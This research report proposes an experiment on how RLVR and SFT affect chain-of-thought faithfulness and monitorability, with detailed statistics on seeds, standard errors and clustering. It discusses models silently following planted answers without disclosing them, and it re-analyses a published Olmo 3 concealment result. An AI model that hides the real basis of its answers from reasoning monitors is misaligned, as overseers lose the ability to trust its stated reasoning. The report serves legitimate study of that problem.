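Published checkpoints come from one training run per stage, so they can't show how much a result would change if the developer trained the model again. Newly trained branches can show this, but only at model sizes a research group can afford. This report proposes an experiment that uses both. No one has run it, and its numbers are planning assumptions unless they come from a named study.

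Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, came closest to such an experiment. They applied RLVR to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of program-generated problems. To measure dependence, they cut each chain of thought short at every token and recorded how much the probability of the final answer differed from its value after the full chain. At 3 billion parameters, dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning ended up vague and unused, a model trained to answer immediately gained about as much accuracy. But on the hardest level of MATH, dependence rose from 0.23 to 0.51.

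Another experiment added a little SFT before RLVR on eight tasks where dependence had been close to zero. With 64 worked solutions from o3-mini, dependence ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them. This suggests that the effect of RLVR depends on the task and on earlier training. However, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, no arm was trained with SFT for as long as the others were trained with RLVR, and only one arm had extra seeds.

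### Public checkpoints and trained arms

The public part of the design covers 30 checkpoints:

- Olmo 3 Think at 7 and 32 billion parameters, after pretraining, at the base model, and after SFT, DPO and RLVR, plus the longer 3.1 run at the larger size (11 checkpoints).
- Olmo 3 Instruct after SFT, DPO and RLVR at both sizes (6).
- The five original versions of RL-Zero at 7 billion parameters (5).
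- Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, as base, SFT, DPO and final models (8).

Testing Tülu 3 as well shows whether a pattern found in Olmo 3 also appears in another model family. Comparing public checkpoints can only estimate the effects of training stages, so isolating the effect of the objective requires training models for the experiment.

| Trained arm | Starting models | Seeds for each | Purpose |
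|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Olmo 3 7B | 8 | Main comparison |
| SFT on the model's own accepted answers | Same three | 8 | Main comparison |
| SFT on traces from each of two teachers | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 4 per teacher | Inherited habits |
| SFT on one teacher's traces, then RLVR | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 4 | Effect of earlier SFT |

All the starting models are base models. Qwen3 is a good choice for the size comparison because both sizes were pretrained on the same number of tokens. Its pretraining data are closed, so the two main arms also start from Olmo 3 7B. OLMo 2's data are also open, but its 1- and 7-billion-parameter models could rarely do the box puzzle in Xin's experiment.

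The two teachers should differ in how often they disclose a planted answer. Otherwise, the experiment can't show whether students inherit that habit.

All the arms use the same 20,000 ReasoningGym problems, none of which resemble the test tasks. Every starting model must solve each problem in some but not all of 16 attempts, so that both main arms can learn from it. Yu and colleagues' settings, with batches of 128 problems and eight attempts per problem, are a practical starting point. Two passes through the problems would take about 310 updates. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, most of the gain in monitorability had appeared by that point. Saving a checkpoint every 50 updates makes it possible to compare the arms at equal compute or equal accuracy.

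A new seed should change everything that could have varied by chance. In RLVR, that includes the responses the model generates during training. For SFT on accepted answers, the researcher therefore needs to sample a new set of answers for each seed, because reusing one set would make SFT look more consistent than it is.

### Tasks, measures and controls

The task that needs written steps is Xin's box puzzle, with between 4 and 40 swaps so that neither small nor large models score near zero or 100% at every number of swaps. Models with 32 or 70 billion parameters may be able to solve some of these puzzles without writing out the steps, so every checkpoint also answers without a chain of thought. If any checkpoint beats chance this way at a given number of swaps, the researcher excludes all puzzles with that number.

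The other task consists of multiple-choice exam questions that every checkpoint usually answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. Each task uses the same 500 questions for every checkpoint.

| Measure | Box puzzle | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Relative following after a changed arrangement | Relative following after a changed intermediate conclusion |
| Disclosure | Silent use of a planted arrangement | Silent use of a planted option |
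| Predictability | Not used | Gain from the model's own explanations, minus the gain from borrowed ones |

Relative following is the rate at which a model continues correctly from an edited step, divided by the rate at which it continues correctly from the true step. The main disclosure score is the share of all questions on which the model follows a cue without saying so, after subtracting choices it would have made anyway. The predictability measure uses a separate set of related two-way decisions.

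Each checkpoint answers every question ten times in each of four conditions: without a cue, with a cue, continuing from a true step, and continuing from an edited step. Across two tasks, this gives 40,000 responses per checkpoint. The planted answer appears in several formats, and half the exam questions have an altered version with a different answer to check for memorization.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to get the same answer from a model every time. In one of his examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the normal temperature. At zero, each score becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The change in temperature may also alter the model's behaviour. For immediate answers that need no reasoning, the researcher can avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities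 of the options directly.

Hardware and software should also stay the same. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran one model on five computing clusters and found that its score on a mathematics competition varied by up to 8%.

Experimenters need to check the disclosure judge on a sample from every training run, because two runs of the same arm may develop different writing styles, and a judge that works well on one could miss disclosures in the other. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the average divergence between human language and a model's output. They prove that rewarding only correct answers places no upper limit on this drift, whereas imitating a fixed dataset does. The proof doesn't establish how much drift will occur, but in their experiments,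 RLVR runs from the same model and data developed distinct ways of writing.

The design produces five scores for each checkpoint. If there were no real effects and the scores were independent, testing each score at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The researcher should therefore choose one main outcome before training begins and publish the analysis plan.

### What counts as one piece of evidence

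Asking one model more questions gives a more precise score for that model, but it doesn't show what another run with the same objective would produce. Suppose an RLVR checkpoint scores 60% on dependence and an SFT checkpoint scores 50%, both with very little measurement error. The two models differ, but the researcher has only one training run for each objective.

For an objective effect averaged over several starting models, a simple variance formula is

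$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\Delta}_O) = \frac{\tau^2}{L} + \frac{2\sigma_s^2}{LR} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_a^2}{LRnK}.$$

$L$ is the number of lineages (one for each starting model), $R$ the number of seeds per arm in each lineage, $n$ the number of questions and $K$ the number of answers to each question. The standard deviations are $\tau$ for the effect across lineages, $\sigma_s$ for scores across seeds, $\omega$ for the difference between arms across questions, and $\sigma_a$ for repeated answers to one question. The formula applies when these sources of variation are independent and every checkpoint answers the same questions.

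The following table uses invented values of $\tau$ = 5 points and $\sigma_s$ = 6 points. It takes $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and $\sigma_a^2 = 1/6$ from Miller's examples, with ten answers per question.

| Design | Lineages | Seeds per arm in each | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of checkpoints | 1 | 1 | 500 | 10.0 |
| Ten times as many questions | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 9.9 |
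| More seeds | 1 | 8 | 500 | 6.0 |
| Same number of runs, spread over more lineages | 4 | 2 | 500 | 4.2 |
| Proposed main comparison | 3 | 8 | 500 | 3.7 |

With one pair of checkpoints, 4,500 extra questions reduce the standard error by only 0.1 points. For generalising to other models, spreading eight runs per arm over four lineages is much better than running all eight from one. A claim about one starting model doesn't need the $\tau^2/L$ term, and dropping it lowers the standard error with eight seeds from 6.0 to 3.4. Three lineages are too few to estimate $\tau$ well, so the claim about other models will remain much less certain than the claim about each starting model.

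*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that varying the training seed on a fixed set of questions leaves out the uncertainty from choosing those questions. It also shows how much more precise a comparison becomes when it uses the same questions for both models. On 164 programming problems, comparing two separate averages can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem, with repeated answers averaged, lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

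Sampling more answers per question soon brings diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, going from one answer per question to ten removes 60% of the variance in a model's score, and no number of answers could remove more than 67%. With 500 questions and ten answers to each, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.8 points between two checkpoints.

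### How much seeds vary

Published estimates of the variation between training runs differ widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The second run did much worse on logic, but all three reasoned in Greek throughout.

Reinforcement learning runs have often been more consistent in accuracy. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding models trained with three seeds per setting had standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion. Rates of specific failures varied more, by 3.3 points in one case. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a margin of 0.02 on final performance from three runs. Three nearly identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026)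 also agreed closely, and the researchers evaluated one checkpoint twice, which helps separate evaluation noise from training noise.

Dependence may be less stable. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should join a conversation or stay silent. Three seeds with the same accuracy reward gave dependence gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, a standard deviation of 0.09. Because the sign changed between seeds, the conclusion from a single run would have depended on which seed was used. The variation between seeds was larger than the difference between the two rewards they compared.

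A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The proposed experiment should therefore begin with a pilot of several seeds in each main arm.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of seeds per arm needed to detect a difference $\Delta$:

$$R \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma_s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

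For a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detection, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 1.28. Given the study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, confirming its largest effect (6.3 points) would have taken about 11 seeds per arm, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40, both more than its budget allowed.

The proposed experiment is designed to detect a 10-point effect, close to the falls of 10.5 and 13.7 points that Han and colleagues found between SFT and finished models. If the standard deviation across seeds is 6 points, the formula gives eight seeds per arm. If it is 9 points, as in Mendi and Bent's runs, the formula gives 17. An interaction is harder to detect because it is the difference between two differences. With eight seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 6 points, the interaction between size and objective would have to be about 14 points to be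 detectable.

### How secure the Olmo 3 concealment result is

The planted-answer study of Olmo 3 32B in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* shows how repeated answers to the same question can make a result look too certain. Each checkpoint gave 2,000 answers, 20 for each of 100 questions. Based on the follow rates, about 380 of these answers followed the cue after SFT, 300 after DPO and 200 after RLVR. The concealment rates among the cue-following answers were 43%, 57% and 51%, respectively.

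If every answer were independent, the standard error of the rise from SFT to DPO would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{380} + \frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{300}} = 0.038.$$

The 14-point rise is 3.7 times this standard error, so it looks unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point fall from DPO to RLVR has a standard error of 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

This calculation ignores the baseline correction. The study's net follow rates imply that the DPO checkpoint would have chosen the planted option even without the cue in about 80 of its 300 cases, and the RLVR checkpoint in about 60 of its 200. That leaves about 220 and 140 cases, and the baseline counts add noise. The second row of the table below assumes that the correction removes the 80 and 60 cases from the silent ones and that each checkpoint also gave 2,000 uncued answers.

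It also treats 20 answers to one question as if they came from 20 questions. The number of concealed answers may depend on the question, from many when the planted answer is easy to justify to none when it is absurd. Miller explains that pooling repeated answers this way gives the wrong standard error, and recommends a clustered one that allows answers to the same question to be correlated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering by passage tripled the standard error.

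The Olmo 3 study doesn't report how the cue-following answers were distributed across questions. Suppose they came from 40 questions at each stage, and that concealment was correlated at 0.3 between answers to the same question. With $m$ answers per question, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + 0.3(m - 1)$, which is 3.6 for SFT, 3.0 for DPO and 2.2 for RLVR.

| Calculation | SFT to DPO: +14 points | DPO to RLVR: −6 points |
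|---|---|---|
| All answers independent | Standard error 3.8, ratio 3.7 | Standard error 4.5, ratio 1.3 |
| With the baseline correction | 4.9, ratio 2.9 | 7.1, ratio 0.9 |
| With the correction and clustering | 8.6, ratio 1.6 | 11.1, ratio 0.5 |

A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance, so under these assumptions even the rise at DPO is uncertain. Comparing the checkpoints question by question, as the researchers did, could reduce that uncertainty if the same questions tend to produce concealment at both stages. The best check would be to draw 100 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the baselines and concealment rates, and repeat this thousands of times. But this would not show whether concealment would rise if Ai2 ran DPO again.

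### The regression

The main analysis gives each training run one score, so the two main arms at the two Qwen3 sizes provide 32 data points. For run $r$,

$$F_r = \beta_0 + \beta_S s_r + \beta_O o_r + \beta_{SO}\, s_r o_r + \beta_K K_r + \varepsilon_r.$$

Size $s$ is −½ for the small model and +½ for the large one. Objective $o$ is −½ for SFT on accepted answers and +½ for RLVR. $K$ is the run's accuracy on the same kind of task, measured on separate questions so that lucky answers don't raise both $K$ and $F$.

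Without $K$, the coefficients are the total effects. For the invented dependence scores used earlier, they would be 25 points for the objective, 35 for size and 30 for the interaction. If $K$ is added, the coefficients estimate the direct effects at equal capability.

The direct effects are less trustworthy because the researcher chooses each run's objective but not its accuracy. If some runs happen to learn to write longer chains, and this makes them both more accurate and more dependent on their reasoning, adjusting for accuracy can bias the estimate of the objective's effect. Every RLVR run may also be more accurate than every SFT run, in which case the regression would have to extrapolate to estimate what equally accurate models would do. Checkpoints saved during training help, because an early RLVR checkpoint may match a late SFT one in accuracy.

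A fuller version can use every response, with random terms for the run and the question. The run term is essential because without it, 5,000 responses from one RLVR model would count as 5,000 independent pieces of evidence about RLVR. The trained part includes Olmo 3 at only one size, 7B, so its runs provide a separate estimate of the objective effect. The public checkpoints need their own analysis by stage.

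More seeds won't make the size effect much more general. With one base model at each size, $\beta_S$ compares two particular models, and anything unusual about either would count as an effect of size.

Two sizes can't establish a scaling curve either. Xin fitted the follows-edit rate $y$ in Qwen3 with

$$y = \ell + (1 - \ell)\,\sigma\left(a(\log_{10} N - b)\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the lowest rate, $a$ sets the steepness, $b$ sets the midpoint and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the DPO loss. Two sizes can't determine three unknowns. The choice of sizes also matters. The rate for the base models rose from 93.1% at 4 billion parameters to 97.3% at 14 billion. Extending a straight line through those two points, on a logarithmic scale of size, predicts 86% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The actual figure was 16%.

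Combining the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 results wouldn't give a four-point scaling curve, because the two families differ in more than size. A group mainly interested in scaling should run the two main arms at all five Qwen3 sizes, with fewer seeds at each size.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions apply to each measure separately, since capability could determine dependence while inherited data determine disclosure. More than one explanation may also be right for the same measure. On the box puzzle, dependence may be nearly complete in every capable model. If so, the exam questions will be more useful for comparing arms.

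A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the objective has no effect. To rule out an effect of 10 points or more, the whole 95% confidence interval must lie between −10 and +10. With a standard error of 3.4 points, that requires an estimate within about 3 points of zero.

| What the result would favour | Trained arms | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | RLVR and SFT on accepted answers differ in the same direction in all three starting models, including at equal accuracy and compute | The measure changes in the same direction between DPO and RLVR in both families |
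| Size | The two Qwen3 sizes differ under both objectives, including at equal accuracy | The larger model differs in the same direction at every stage in both families |
| Capability | Differences between arms and sizes disappear at equal accuracy | The measure changes when accuracy changes and stays steady when accuracy does |
| Inherited data | Students of the two teachers differ in the same way as their teachers | The change appears in Think-SFT but not in RL-Zero |
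| Interaction | The effect of RLVR differs clearly between the Qwen3 sizes, or appears only after SFT on a teacher's traces | RLVR changes the measure at one size but not the other, with the same pattern in both families |
| No conclusion | The confidence interval includes both zero and a 10-point effect, the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 arms disagree, or the result changes with the cue's format | Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 show opposite patterns |
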